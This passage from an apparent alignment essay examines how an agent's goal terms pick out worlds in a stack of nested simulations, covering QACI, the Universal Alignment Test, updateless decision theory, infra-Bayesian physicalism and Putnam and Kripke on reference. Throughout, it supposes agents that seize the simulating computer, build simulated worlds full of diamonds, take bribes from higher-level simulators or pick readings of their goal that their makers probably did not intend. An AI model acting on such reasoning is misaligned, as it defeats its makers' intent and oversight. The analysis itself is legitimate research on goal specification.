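The rule about the nearest match assumes that forgers arrive late, but the people in World 1 could be early. They can pause World 2 as soon as the question file changes and write an answer before anyone in World 2 has read the question. They can also compute the signature, since they control the makers' computer, which is able to compute it. They wouldn't have to reveal themselves, because the question file contains a question only in the hypothetical case, and it is enough that they would interfere in that case. This is Christiano's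 richer agent again, and none of the safeguards in QACI seems to exclude it.

### Simulated, copied and depicted makers

If nobody in World 1 interferes, it makes little difference to QACI that World 2 is a simulation. The AI can find the makers' files directly, by treating World 2 as a universe of its own, or indirectly, by starting with World 1 and finding the computer that runs World 2. Suppose World 2 takes 1,200 bits to describe on its own, World 1 takes 1,000, and finding World 2 inside World 1 takes another 300. The direct route is 100 bits shorter, so it gets 2^100 times as much weight. If World 1 needed only 500 bits, the indirect route would be 400 bits shorter. The 1/n² rule reduces the indirect route's weight if World 1's computer is slow. If the computer takes a million steps to calculate one step of World 2, each search through time divides that route's weight by 10^12, equivalent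 to adding about 40 bits.

Both routes lead to the same file and the same person, so without interference they give the same answer. The indirect route is dangerous because it includes people who could interfere. QACI is therefore safest when World 2 is much easier to describe than anything that might be simulating it.

Copies are harder to deal with. Suppose World 1 runs 100 copies of World 2, which are identical until the AI starts and differ afterwards. "The world of the people who wrote my code" then refers to 100 worlds. The designers could define the goal as the total number of diamonds across these worlds or as the average. The two rules rank actions the same way if the number of copies is fixed, but if the AI could persuade the people in World 1 to run more copies, only the total would give it a reason to. In QACI, copies that are equally easy to find have equal weight, so running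 more of them can sway the AI's choice, as it did with the two drills. Deliberately running more copies to sway the AI is a form of probable environment hacking.

The makers may also exist only as characters. Suppose World 3 contains a laboratory in which simulated programmers appear to be building the agent, while the people who really wrote its code are in World 2. Or suppose that people in World 1 wrote the code and planted it in World 2, where the programmers falsely remember writing it. The methods for finding the makers can then select different worlds:

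| Situation | Whoever fits a description of the makers | Whoever wrote the code | Whoever types messages to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in World 2 wrote the code and type to the agent | World 2 | World 2 | World 2 |
| World 3 contains likenesses of them, who type to the agent | World 2 or World 3 | World 2 | World 3 |
| People in World 1 planted the code in World 2, where programmers type to the agent | World 2 | World 1 | World 2 |

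Tracing the code works well in the second situation, because World 2's programmers had the code before World 3 existed. In the third situation, it ties the goal to World 1, whose people are strangers to those in World 2. Nobody in World 2 would want that, although the people in World 1 can fairly claim to be the makers. A designer can't avoid the conflict by requiring all three methods to agree, because the agent would then have no goal in the second and third situations.

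In the second situation, QACI would select whichever world contained the files. If the simulated programmers generated their own random question file and nobody in World 2 had a copy, the search would find the simulated programmers. Their hypothetical answer would depend on how well World 3 simulates people. A detailed simulation might produce a thoughtful reply, while a crude one that only imitated a busy laboratory might produce nothing after a week, or something no real person would have written.

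Deciding who made a system is often hard in ordinary projects, because thousands of people may have contributed code or data and others paid for it. This makes it difficult to choose whose values an agent should follow, but it hardly affects the choice of level, because all these people live in the same world and the agent could use any of them to identify it. A mistake about who the makers are would matter only if the agent included someone from another level.

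### The Universal Alignment Test

A designer might hope to benefit from the doubt about who the makers are. *A robust pointer to human values*, by Green, Gurkenglas and colleagues, describes one such proposal, the Universal Alignment Test, which began with a researcher known as plex. The proposal would give an AI a single desire, for an agent with similar goals to control the world one level up. In the paper's main case, the AI and its makers share a world, so the goal concerns a world above both.

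The argument depends on "aligning simulators", civilisations that have enough computing power to simulate a world like ours but don't know how to build a safe AI. They might run simulations to see how different AI designs treat the people who appear to have created them, and then build one that treats them well. An AI that wants a similar agent to control the simulators' world should therefore treat its own apparent creators well.

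The simulators don't have to share our values. If the AI guessed what they wanted and did it here, they could conclude that a copy in their own world would ignore them and try to please the world above theirs. To pass the test, the AI has to serve its local, apparent creators. This can work even if the simulators notice the trick. If they build the design, it will have the same reason to treat them well, because somebody further up might be testing it.

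The AI also doesn't need to believe that there is a higher level. Its utility is the same in every world without one, so those worlds don't affect its decisions, just as the quantum universes didn't affect those of the repaired version of AIXI-atomic. Even if it became almost certain that no one was simulating it, it would still plan for the case in which someone was. Green and colleagues acknowledge that this could cause trouble once a civilisation fills many galaxies, because very few possible simulators could be running it and it becomes hard to predict what those few would want. They hope that the AI will have committed itself much earlier to serving its creators, perhaps by building a successor with that goal and then shutting down.

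This plan works only if "one level up" refers to a different world when someone copies the AI to another level. Suppose the makers in World 2 test the AI in World 3, among simulated programmers. The AI treats the programmers well, hoping that a similar agent will control World 2. If the makers then build the AI in World 2, the new copy must want control of World 1. If its goal still referred to World 2, it could achieve the goal by taking over World 2 and would have no reason to please the people there.

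An earlier version of the proposal, in which the AI only wanted someone to run a copy of it one level up, was vulnerable to hostile simulators. A superintelligence that wanted paperclips could promise to run the copy if the AI first built a paperclip maximiser here. Keeping the promise would take very little of the superintelligence's resources, and there might be far more hostile superintelligences than civilisations running honest tests. Green and colleagues responded by making the AI want full control of a universe at least as large as ours appears to be. A hostile simulator would then have to give up about as much as it could gain.

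Kosoy pointed out that if the design really does serve its creators perfectly, a superintelligence would lose nothing by offering the bribe. One that valued paperclips could hand over its universe, and the new AI would fill it with paperclips. Green and colleagues answer that an AI which accepted this bribe would have shown that it takes bribes from the level above. Once it was running in the superintelligence's world, it might betray its new creator for an offer from further up, so the superintelligence would have good reason not to build it. The proposal's status note says that the team was still trying to fix a bribery problem.

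Buck Shlegeris, another researcher who commented on the idea, doubted it would work, mainly because nobody knows how to give an AI an exact utility function. The designers would also need to define "one level up" and control over resources, and Green and colleagues have neither definition. They mention that under a poor definition, an AI in a distant galaxy of our own universe might count as one level up and might offer its own bribes.

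*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes a related approach, in which AI systems internalise an engineered worldview called Simulation Theology. It argues that supervision produces only conditional compliance. An AI might stop believing in Simulation Theology if the evidence went against it, whereas the Universal Alignment Test is designed to work even when the AI is nearly certain that nobody is simulating it.

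Green and colleagues think their idea is worth exploring, but they quote a message from plex saying "there are so many ways this could go wrong". The status note recommends merging the project with QACI, which seemed easier to implement and somewhat less likely to end in disaster.

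## The view that no single level should be chosen

Every anchor discussed so far has to pick out one world, and it can pick one that the makers didn't intend. A level-neutral goal avoids this problem by valuing diamonds wherever they occur, simulated or not. An agent in World 3 with such a goal would value diamonds in all three worlds. Supporters of this view often add that the agent shouldn't ask which level it is on, because the same decision procedure may be running on several levels at once.

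### One decision in several worlds

The claim about decision procedures comes from Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, condenses to "You're all your copies at once." The agent starts with a weight for each possible universe and never changes these weights. When it has to choose, it considers every copy of itself that has the same information and faces the same decision. It then picks the act a with the highest value of

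V(a) = Σ w(u) × U(u | a), summed over all universes u,

where w(u) is the weight of universe u, and U(u | a) is the utility of that universe if all those copies do a. Evidence still matters, because copies that have seen different things face different decisions. A universe where no copy has the agent's information adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect the choice.

A reader asked whether the weights were just probabilities. cousin_it replied by asking what they would be probabilities of. An algorithm that sorts the list (1, 3, 2) is in every universe that runs it, and there is no further fact about which one it is "really" in.

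This view changes the problem of the two drills, where drill A uncovers a diamond only for the robot in World 2 and drill B only for its copy in World 3. An agent that wants to see a diamond has to decide how likely it is to be each copy. An updateless agent with a level-neutral goal doesn't have to, because either drill uncovers one diamond in total. If drill A uncovered two diamonds, the agent would use it without any view about which world it was in.

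The calculation assumes that a diamond in World 2 is worth as much as one in World 3. Designers who valued World 2 diamonds ten times as much could put that into U, and the same decision theory would still work. They can therefore give up the question "which level am I on?" and still decide how much each world matters to the goal.

### Utility over every computable universe

In 2015, Vanessa Kosoy, writing under the name Squark, proposed a way to define utility for every computable universe at once. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* represents a universe as an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, x, on the assumption that a sequence can encode any reality we can imagine. The utility function takes the whole sequence as its input and returns a number within fixed limits. Its expected value is

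E(U) = ∫ U(x) dμ(x),

where μ is the Solomonoff measure, which weights sequences by the programs that generate them. As in AIXI's prior, each extra bit halves a program's weight.

Kosoy's example is an agent in the Game of Life that wants gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. The designers want to free it from the assumption that the Game of Life is the whole of reality. They fix a code, f, that translates any history of the grid into a sequence and back again, including histories that break the game's rules. The utility of a sequence is then roughly

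U(x) = Σ βᵗ × (gₜ − γ × bₜ), summed over all times t.

At time t, gₜ is the number of gliders in cells that follow the rules, and bₜ is the number of cells that break them. The constant β, between 0 and 1, gives later times less weight, and γ sets the penalty for broken rules. A sequence of random noise decodes into a grid that breaks the rules almost everywhere, so it scores badly.

This function accounts for computers running the Game of Life in our universe through the measure, which covers every program, so it needs no explicit search for them. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates a description of our universe, and a 200-bit program reads the cells of a game on somebody's laptop from that description. Together they form a 1,200-bit program whose output f can decode, so the gliders on the laptop count with a weight of 2^(−1200). The agent will care about gliders in any medium, but more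 about those that a short program can find.

An agent that has worked out its universe's physics can use a shortcut, which Squark (2015), in *The Role of Physics in UDT*, derives. Applying U directly to the universes that the physical theory allows would miss most of what the agent values, because the theory and the utility function encode the world in different ways. The agent should instead add up the results of many cheap translation programs r, giving each a weight of 2^(−length(r)):

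E(U) ≈ constant + Σ 2^(−length(r)) × E[U(r(x))], summed over all r.

Replacing the gliders with diamonds shows that the goal is level-neutral in that simulated diamonds count, but it does not weight the levels equally. Suppose the agent has learned World 1's physics. A 300-bit program can read off the diamonds in World 2, while World 3's diamonds need 330 bits because the program has to find World 2's computer first. A diamond in World 2 then counts 2^30 (about a billion) times as much as one in World 3. World 3 also enters the sum as a universe in its own right, which would narrow the gap if its laws were simple.

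Readers questioned where those weights come from. One suspected that f would have to recognise gliders in raw physics, so most of the difficulty would be in defining f. Kosoy answered that f only translates between formats, and that replacing it changes the weights by a factor of at most about 2^K, where K is the length of the shortest program that converts one format into the other. The reader pointed out that 2^K can be very large, and that evidence corrects a badly chosen probability but not a badly chosen utility function.

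The weights are also lower for places and times that are hard to specify. Kosoy argued that without such a penalty, Boltzmann brains, minds that form by chance out of random matter, would dominate the calculation. Another reader accepted the need for some penalty but saw no strong argument for this one, and doubted that a moment with a simple date should matter much more than other moments in the same era. The penalty also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Kosoy suggested treating the weights and the utilities as a single package, so that choosing another language amounts to choosing another utility function. The measure is then part of what the designers value, and they are responsible for giving World 2 more weight than World 3.

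The same reader asked why only a program's output should count. A program that prints a late stretch of a universe's history must first compute the earlier history, which may contain as many gliders.

### Which computations a world runs

Kosoy's later theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, makes the computations themselves the objects of value. Kosoy developed it with Alexander Appel and explains it in an interview with Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a whole set of probability distributions where an ordinary Bayesian agent has one, and it judges each plan by the worst distribution in the set. This lets it represent Knightian uncertainty, in which it has no single probability for an event. The theory uses losses, so lower numbers are better. Its main objects are:

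| Object | What it is |
|---|---|
| Computational universe | A list that assigns an output to every program |
| Physical state | One way the physical world could be, across all of space and time; each hypothesis can describe these states in its own terms |
| Hypothesis | A joint belief about the computational universe and the physical state |
| Bridge transform | A procedure that turns a hypothesis into a belief about which programs the physical world runs |
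| Loss function | A rule that gives a number depending on which programs run and what they output |

The bridge transform compares what the physical world would look like if a program had different outputs. Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and a hypothesis predicts that a lamp will be on with probability 90% if the output is 1 and 20% if it is 0. The predictions differ by 70 percentage points, so the program is running with probability at least 70%. If the lamp were always on for one output and always off for the other, the program would certainly be running. If the output made no difference to anything physical, the agent would have no reason to think the program was running.

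This test requires the agent to be uncertain about the output. If it is already sure that 2 + 2 = 4, it has no alternative output to consider, and under the theory, every universe counts as running that sum.

The agent uses the same test to find itself. It knows its own source code, which maps a history of observations to an action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it compares a world where its code responds to a red room by lifting the left hand with one where its code responds by lifting the right. If the two worlds differ, something in them is running the agent's code with a red room as input.

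To define a goal about diamonds, designers choose a theory of physics in which diamond has a clear meaning. The agent then values computations that simulate this physics and contain a lot of diamond. Unlike AIXI-atomic, a physicalist agent can accept that its universe is quantum and look for atomic computations within it. Kosoy and Appel leave open how to define the loss if the chosen physics involves chance.

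### Simulations and second copies

A physicalist agent's loss depends only on which programs run and what they output, so it can't depend on what they run on. Filan tests this with World A, which runs on quantum mechanics and simulates a classical world, and World B, which runs on classical mechanics and simulates a quantum world. Kosoy agrees that the loss function can't really distinguish them. For the same reason, World 3's diamonds are worth the same as they would be if nobody were simulating World 3. When the agent learns about World 2, it learns what is running the computation, which was never part of its goal.

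Running a program a second time has no effect on the loss either, because the program was already running. Kosoy argues that there is no such thing as the number of copies, only whether the universe runs a program with a certain input. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies of an AI, and they still do if someone puts them side by side. But one machine could also compute every byte twice to guard against errors, or simply have thicker wires, and Kosoy sees no clear point at which two copies become one.

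If the makers run 99 identical copies of World 3, the two drills remain equally good for a physicalist agent. Under Kosoy's 2015 function, the extra copies favour drill B. A different program can extract each copy, so 99 copies that are equally easy to find have about 99 times the weight of one. That still wouldn't outweigh a billionfold advantage for World 2 like the one in the example above. The two accounts agree that simulated diamonds count but disagree about whether duplicates add weight. Copies with different inputs are separate computations even for a physicalist, so a universe can run the same agent in both a red room and a green one.

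*the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* raises a difficulty for anyone who thinks the number of copies is meaningless. Suppose one result of a quantum experiment is twice as likely as another because twice as many otherwise identical copies of you see it. If the number of copies is meaningless, it can't explain the difference in probability. The post offers this as a simplified picture rather than the many-worlds interpretation itself, but finds a similar tension there. Kosoy has sketched a version of quantum mechanics for physicalist agents that avoids the problem. It has only one universe, in which each measurable quantity takes a single value with the usual probability, so there are ordinarily no duplicates to count.

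### Whether a computed diamond is a diamond

The designers of a level-neutral goal have to decide whether a computed diamond counts as a diamond. If it doesn't, all the diamonds in Worlds 2 and 3 are excluded, since computers produce them. Only World 1's diamonds then count, so the goal is tied to the base level after all. The designers could try to exclude only the simulations that the agent runs itself, but the agent would then need to know which level is its own.

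If simulated diamonds count, the agent may find it easier to simulate diamonds than to mine them. Like the agent whose goal followed it from level to level, a physicalist agent has reason to build a World 4 and fill it with a trillion diamonds. It doesn't have to simulate mining, because it can choose a starting state in which the diamonds already exist.

Storing the number "one trillion" in memory would provide no evidence that a program simulating the diamonds is running. The bridge transform tests whether the physical world would look different if that program had a different output, and the stored number would stay the same.

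The resources needed to simulate a diamond therefore depend on the physics that the designers choose. A one-carat diamond contains about 10^22 carbon atoms. If the definition requires simulating every atom, a computer made of ordinary matter would probably need far more atoms than the diamond itself, and mining would take fewer resources. If the definition refers only to large-scale properties such as hardness and shape, a few thousand numbers might be enough. Kosoy and Appel allow either kind of definition and say that neither is the right one. A designer who picked the simpler physics for convenience could get an agent that simulates diamonds and never obtains physical ones.

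The way the loss is calculated makes this more likely. The loss depends on the best history that is running, and anything left uncomputed is assumed to turn out as badly as possible. If World 4 has a trillion diamonds, World 3 would need more than a trillion to improve the result. The agent has no reason to mine in World 3 unless mining helps it run World 4 or something better.

### Programs that should not run

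Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory. The principle is that the loss can never go up because more programs are running. If R is the agent's program when it sees a red room, and G is the same program when it sees a green one, the loss function must satisfy

L(neither) ≥ L(R) ≥ L(R and G),

and the same with G in the middle. The destruction of everything the agent cares about is always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, the worst outcome is death.

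An agent can be certain that a program is running, but never that one isn't, because any description of the world might leave out detail. Kosoy gives the example of unknown structures beneath quantum fields that encode suffering people. Suppose the designers assign a loss of 10 if a program that simulates someone in agony is running and 0 if it isn't. The agent can't rule out that the program is already running somewhere, and it judges every plan by the worst case. Its worst-case loss is therefore 10 whether or not it starts the program, so it has no reason not to start it.

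Most people can imagine a world so bad that it would be better if it didn't exist. A physicalist agent can rank a world of happy miners above a world of miserable ones, since its loss function can score histories in any order. But if it runs both, only the better one affects the loss, so the agent has no reason to avoid running the miserable one as well. This is a serious flaw in a goal that already encourages the agent to simulate worlds.

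Kosoy and Appel consider several responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, since nothing in our evolution required it. People who prefer death to some lives might do so because they believe death isn't really the end. Perhaps the theory is wrong, or perhaps we should accept its odd consequences. They also argue that the practical harm might be small. An AI that applied the principle to its user's values would choose wrongly between the end of everything and something worse, but they think it would face that choice only after things had already gone badly wrong. They concede that an AI serving several people could be more dangerous. It might give Alice a separate world designed for her, in which terrible things happen to a copy of Bob, and count this as no loss to Bob.

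In April 2025, Ogren developed a non-monotonic version of infra-Bayesian physicalism, which is meant to allow preferences that a program not run. Any such version has to change how the agent treats programs for which it has no evidence. Kosoy and Appel had earlier considered assuming that those programs aren't running, which could give the agent a reason to leave the agony program alone. In the original theory, though, learning a more detailed description of the world only narrows down what the agent already believed about which programs run. With the added assumption, the agent could discover that a program is running after having been certain that it wasn't. Kosoy and Appel expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.

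### Caring about one world in particular

Even without monotonicity, makers who want diamonds in World 2 can't express that preference directly. The loss function can't refer to "our world" because it is not a program or an output. Filan asks about a similar case, in which someone wants chairs if the universe is classical but sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy replies that in some sense a physicalist agent can't have this preference. Kosoy adds that some people may find this objectionable, while others may find it liberating because they no longer have to say what separates a simulation from the real thing.

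If the makers describe World 2 by its contents, such as its history, its cities and their own names, they are describing a computation, and any machine that runs a matching computation satisfies the description. Suppose they build the agent in World 2 and ask for diamonds in the vault of a particular bank. The agent could simulate the bank, the city and as much of the history as the description requires, with the vault full from the start. The real vault is also part of a computation, since World 2 is itself a simulation, so the agent might fill that one if doing so took fewer resources, but it would have no other reason to prefer it.

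A more detailed description would take more computing power to imitate. The makers could specify a whole arrangement in which people build an agent, test it in a simulation and then release it. The agent could still look for the computation that fits this description using the least computing power, and that might be a small model of the whole project. For cases in which someone simulates the agent to predict its choices, Kosoy and Appel suggest a loss function that counts only the copies in "baseline reality". Makers who adopted that idea would have to define baseline reality, and if they defined it as the unsimulated world, their own diamonds in World 2 wouldn't count.

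## Whether a goal's terms mean what the agent meets or what its makers meant

Makers who can't describe World 2 in a way that rules out every imitation might rely on the word "diamond" instead. If the word already refers to the stones in their world, the agent only has to use it correctly. But the agent learned the word in World 3, where every stone it has handled is simulated. On one account of how words get their referents, the agent's word refers to those simulated stones, while on another it refers to the stones its makers were talking about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam did much to develop both accounts.

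### The brain in the vat

Putnam argued in 1981, in an argument Chalmers summarises, that nobody can truly say "I am a brain in a vat". Suppose Ann's brain has spent its whole life in a laboratory vat, receiving signals from a simulation.

1. A word refers to whatever causally governs its use.
2. Simulated brains and simulated vats govern Ann's use of "brain" and "vat", since she has never come across any others.
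3. When she says "I am a brain in a vat", she therefore means that she is a brain of the simulated kind in a vat of the simulated kind.
4. She is no such thing, because her brain is in the laboratory. Her sentence is false.
5. The sentence is also false when somebody with an ordinary brain in an ordinary skull says it. Nobody can say it truly, so anyone can reject it without looking for evidence.

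The same premise supports the embedded level. The agent's use of "diamond" depends on World 3 stones, so the word refers to them. If someone tells the agent that it has never seen a real diamond, it can correctly answer that it has seen thousands.

The argument depends on which causes help determine what a word refers to. Ann's laboratory brain helps to cause every word she says, and the makers' stones are part of the reason the word "diamond" exists in the agent's code. Chalmers thinks the causal theory is too loose to settle this. It requires some causal connection between a word and its referent but doesn't specify what kind is enough. "Phlogiston", an old chemical term for a substance that burning was supposed to release, had many causal connections to fires but referred to nothing.

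Chalmers also thinks the argument works only for certain words. What "brain" and "water" refer to depends on the speaker's surroundings, but "friend", "action" and "computer" mean the same for Ann as for her captors, unless she is relying on other people's usage. So if designers gave an agent the goal of making as many computers as possible, it would cover computers in all three worlds, while a goal of making as many diamonds as possible would cover only those in World 3.

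### Objects made of bits

Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any theory of reference. He argues that if physicists found a layer of computation beneath electrons, we would still believe in electrons. We would also still believe in them if we learned that beings outside space and time had started the computation, or that our minds ran outside space and time. The hypothesis that we have always lived in a simulation combines these three hypotheses and adds that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world. Learning that it was true should therefore not stop us from believing in electrons or diamonds.

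Chalmers answers the objection that simulating carbon doesn't produce carbon by arguing that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could turn out to be what physics consists of. In his view, it doesn't matter what carries out the computation or whether anyone meant it as a simulation, but it must connect to somebody's experiences in the right way. He would call an isolated program in which nobody perceives or acts just a simulation.

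Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), restates the view in terms of roles. Photons are whatever plays the photon role, and space is whatever plays the space role, which includes letting nearby things interact more than distant ones. Terry Horgan objects that experience acquaints us directly with space, and that spatial words can't refer to digital properties. If he is right, a simulated stone has no size or shape and could hardly be a diamond. Chalmers answers that the space we seem to experience is Euclidean and the same for every observer. People have heights even though physics has shown that the space around us is neither.

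Christopher Peacocke objects with the example of a flat world in which sounds affect only sounds close to them in pitch. Pitch then works partly like a third dimension, but Peacocke doesn't think it is one. Chalmers replies that if we discovered we had always lived in such a world, and pitch also caused our experiences of location along the third dimension, we would say we had learned what that dimension consists of. He finds the case less clear if pitch plays no part in experience. To cover an agent with a camera but no experiences, his view would have to work without appealing to experience.

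Even if Chalmers is right, the makers have no reason to be content with World 3 stones. He holds that the word "hands" refers to simulated hands when an inhabitant of the simulation uses it, but not when someone outside does. Likewise, the agent can hold up a stone and truly say "this is a diamond", while a maker who points at the same stone on a screen and says "that is a diamond" says something false. They don't disagree, because they mean different things by "diamond". On his view, the agent isn't deluded, but the makers still don't have diamonds in their own sense of the word.

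### Worlds built to deceive

In *Illusory world skepticism* (2024), Schneider accepts that simulated objects are real but denies that this answers the sceptic. She imagines Pandora, a superintelligent AI that builds a world with made-up laws, a fake history and an invented religion, and fills it with deceptive AIs. She contrasts this with simulations that aim at precision, such as models of particle collisions and the climate. The inhabitants of Pandora's world are surrounded by real objects but are still badly wrong about their situation. Schneider doesn't say that we probably live in such a world, but she thinks that if we are in a simulation, the possibility is too serious to dismiss as fiction. Hanley (2016) also denies that Chalmers has an antidote to scepticism, arguing from what words for kinds of things mean.

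Chalmers would say that a builder's intentions don't affect whether the stones exist, though he allows that many beliefs can be false in a simulation. An agent created yesterday with false memories is wrong about the past but mostly right about what is in front of it. Pandora's fake history would matter more to a goal about a particular stone with a famous past, since there may never have been such a stone, than to a goal about diamonds in general.

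Deception can affect general words too, if it goes far enough. Suppose that World 3 contains no lasting pattern for a diamond. One routine draws a sparkle when the agent looks, another returns a result when it scratches the stone, and the two are unconnected. Chalmers thinks that if our experiences of an object had no common source at all, the object wouldn't exist. The two routines do have a common source in the simulator's plan, but the plan is a poor candidate for what "diamond" names. On Putnam's premise, the agent's goal would then have nothing definite to refer to at the embedded level.

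Tests of AI agents don't fit neatly into either of Schneider's categories. The makers might copy World 2's physics into World 3 as exactly as they can, but plant false evidence that the agent is already at work in their laboratory. The agent could then correctly identify which stones are diamonds while being mistaken about who will ever wear them.

### Words learned from other people

Putnam's earlier work gives the makers a better case. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech, and his idea of one is exactly the same as his idea of the other. His word "elm" still names elms, because other speakers can tell the trees apart and he relies on them. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour, a term he introduced in this paper. Similarly, most people who wear gold rings can't test for gold, and don't need to as long as somebody can. Putnam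 compares such words to a steamship, which takes several people to operate.

An agent that relied on its makers in this way could mean World 2 diamonds without ever having met one, because the jewellers and chemists who decide hard cases are in World 2. The agent would then be wrong about every stone it had handled. Its mistake would be somewhat like the one in Putnam's example, where Archimedes applies the Greek word for gold to a metal that only modern tests can distinguish from gold. Putnam thinks Archimedes would have been mistaken, even though nobody at the time could have corrected him.

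In *Naming and Necessity*, his 1970 lectures, Kripke describes how names pass from speaker to speaker. Someone gives a thing a name, perhaps by pointing at it, and others pick the name up in conversation. A person at the far end of the chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him. The speaker's beliefs about the chain don't change what the name refers to. In one of Kripke's examples, a man learned the name "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator, but wrongly remembers getting it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. He still refers to the orator. Likewise, an agent that wrongly believed it had learned "diamond" from simulated programmers could still mean what people in World 2 meant.

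This works only if each person who receives a name intends to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you aren't talking about the emperor when you use it, although a causal chain leads back to him. An agent whose training only attached the label "diamond" to a pattern in its camera data seems closer to the aardvark's owner than to the admirer of Feynman. For deference to work, the agent's makers have to build in a substitute for this intention, such as a rule that their judgement overrides the agent's.

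The chain may also lose its original referent. Kripke says that children who talk about Santa Claus probably aren't referring to the historical saint at the other end of the chain. Suppose the makers copy the vocabulary of World 2's jewellers into simulated jewellers. These jewellers spend years applying "diamond" to World 3 stones, then teach the word to the agent. Every expert the agent has consulted uses the word for World 3 stones, so Putnam's division of linguistic labour would favour those stones as its referent, even though the word came from World 2.

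### "This world" as a description and as a name

Designers could try to avoid these problems by specifying diamonds "in this world". That phrase can mean two things, which Kripke's distinction between descriptions and names helps to separate. "The President of the United States in 1970" picks out Richard Nixon, but it would have picked out Hubert Humphrey if Humphrey had won the election. "Nixon" picks out Nixon even when we discuss what would have happened if he had lost. Kripke calls a term rigid if it keeps its referent in this way.

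People can use a description to introduce a rigid term. In Kripke's example, someone defines one metre as the length of a certain stick at a certain time. The stick determines which length the word names, but it doesn't become part of the word's meaning, so we can say that the stick would have been longer than a metre if someone had heated it.

Kripke's distinction needs some adapting, because his possible worlds are ways things could have gone, whereas the worlds in the stack all exist together. If "this world" is short for "the world that contains my camera and arm", the goal refers to whichever world contains them at the time. The designers could instead use the description once, to introduce a name such as "Home", which would keep referring to World 3 wherever the agent went. Fixing the level at switch-on works the same way.

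In ordinary English, each use of "this" refers to one thing, but a later use may refer to something else. If the agent stores its goal as a sentence and reads it again every morning, each reading is arguably a new use. A goal that looks like a name could then behave like a description, referring to different things on different mornings.

Putnam thinks that words like "water" have a hidden "this" in them, since water is whatever is the same kind of liquid as the water around here. He considers two ways of reading such a definition. Applied to levels, they are:

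- **World-relative:** a stone in world W is a diamond if it is the same kind as the samples in W.
- **Rigid:** a stone in world W is a diamond if it is the same kind as the samples in World 3, whichever world W is.

Putnam defends the rigid reading using an imaginary planet, Twin Earth. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, which he calls XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argues that even then, people on Earth used "water" for H₂O alone, while their duplicates on Twin Earth used it for XYZ.

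The rigid reading still doesn't confine "diamond" to World 3, because a stone in World 2 also counts if it is the same kind of thing as the World 3 samples. Both consist of carbon atoms with four bonds each, but a World 2 computer produces the World 3 stones and a World 1 computer produces the World 2 stones. Putnam's test is whether two things share their important physical properties. If that comparison stops at the atoms, the agent's word covers stones in both worlds and its goal is close to level-neutral. If it continues down to the hardware, only World 3 stones count.

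### An agent trained in one world and released into another

These differences matter when the makers want to use the trained agent. Suppose they train it in World 3 for 1,000 days and reward it for each diamond it mines. World 3's physics copies World 2's down to the atoms. They then switch the agent off, connect it to a robot in World 2 and switch it on again without telling it about the move. It keeps mining, and after ten days it has 10,000 stones in a shed. On the eleventh day it finds the computer that ran World 3.

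Similarly, Putnam's space travellers arrive on Twin Earth, assume that "water" means the same there as on Earth, and correct themselves once they discover that the liquid called "water" there is XYZ. Whether the agent should correct itself depends on how its word got its referent.

| What "diamond" covers | Does the agent count the 10,000 stones in the shed? | Does it still count the stones in World 3? |
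|---|---|---|
| The same kind as the training samples, including what produces the atoms | No | Yes |
| The same kind as the training samples, as far as the atoms | Yes | Yes |
| Whatever the makers call "diamond" | Yes | No |
| Whatever plays the role of diamond in the world where the agent now acts | Yes | No |

If what produces the atoms matters, the agent has wasted ten days and now has the same reason to take control of the computer as an agent whose goal stays with its starting level. If only the atoms matter, it can keep the shed, but it may still prefer the computer, where stones take much less effort to make. If the word covers whatever the makers call "diamond", the agent learns that its makers spent 1,000 days rewarding it for digging up things that weren't diamonds. It would carry on mining, as would an agent whose word covers whatever plays the role in the world where it now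 acts.

All four versions would have behaved identically during training, as long as the agent never suspected that World 3 was a simulation, so the makers can't tell from the training record which version they have. More training of the same sort won't help, because every stone in World 3 fits all four meanings until the agent learns that it is in a simulation.

Chalmers's remark about being anchored to the world one has lived in longest suggests a fifth possibility. Taken literally, it means that the agent's word would start referring to World 2 stones after 1,000 days there, even though the agent had learned nothing new. The date of the switch would also depend on whose clock we use, since a fast computer might have run all 1,000 days of training in an afternoon. Chalmers meant the remark to describe what people's thoughts are about, and it would make a poor design rule.

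### What a theory of meaning can settle

None of these arguments forces designers to give the agent a particular goal. Putnam says there is no remaining problem about what "water" names once we recognise that the two planets use it in two senses. Designers can likewise use "diamond₂" for stones in their own world and "diamond₃" for stones in the simulation, and then choose one. Kripke also grants that a speaker can stipulate what a name will refer to. Even if Putnam's 1981 argument is right about what the agent's word would ordinarily mean, the designers can still make the agent care about something else.

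Despite that argument, an agent in World 3 can refer to World 2, and so can have a goal about it. It can do this with what Chalmers calls neutral words, such as "computer" and "cause", which mean the same at every level. They let the agent think about the world containing the computer that runs World 3, and about whatever the people there call "diamond". The designers still have to identify the right people, but the agent doesn't need to have met them.

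A theory of meaning matters more if the makers write the goal in ordinary language and leave the agent to interpret it. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that "diamonds" means World 2 stones and a 30% chance that it means World 3 stones. It could mine 100,000 stones in World 2, or get a trillion in World 3 with one command to the computer. If it multiplies each number by the chance that those stones count, mining is worth 70,000 and the command 300 billion, so it will choose the command even though it thinks the makers probably meant the stones in their own world.

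The agent could instead ask its makers what they meant, but this works only if they have their own way of telling what a diamond is. Kripke points out that if everyone uses a name for whoever other people use it for, the name never gets a referent. A similar problem would arise if the makers had come to rely on the agent to identify diamonds and answered that they wanted whatever it had been trained to recognise. Their answer would depend on the agent's understanding of the term, which is what the agent had asked them to settle.

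## When the number of levels is unknown

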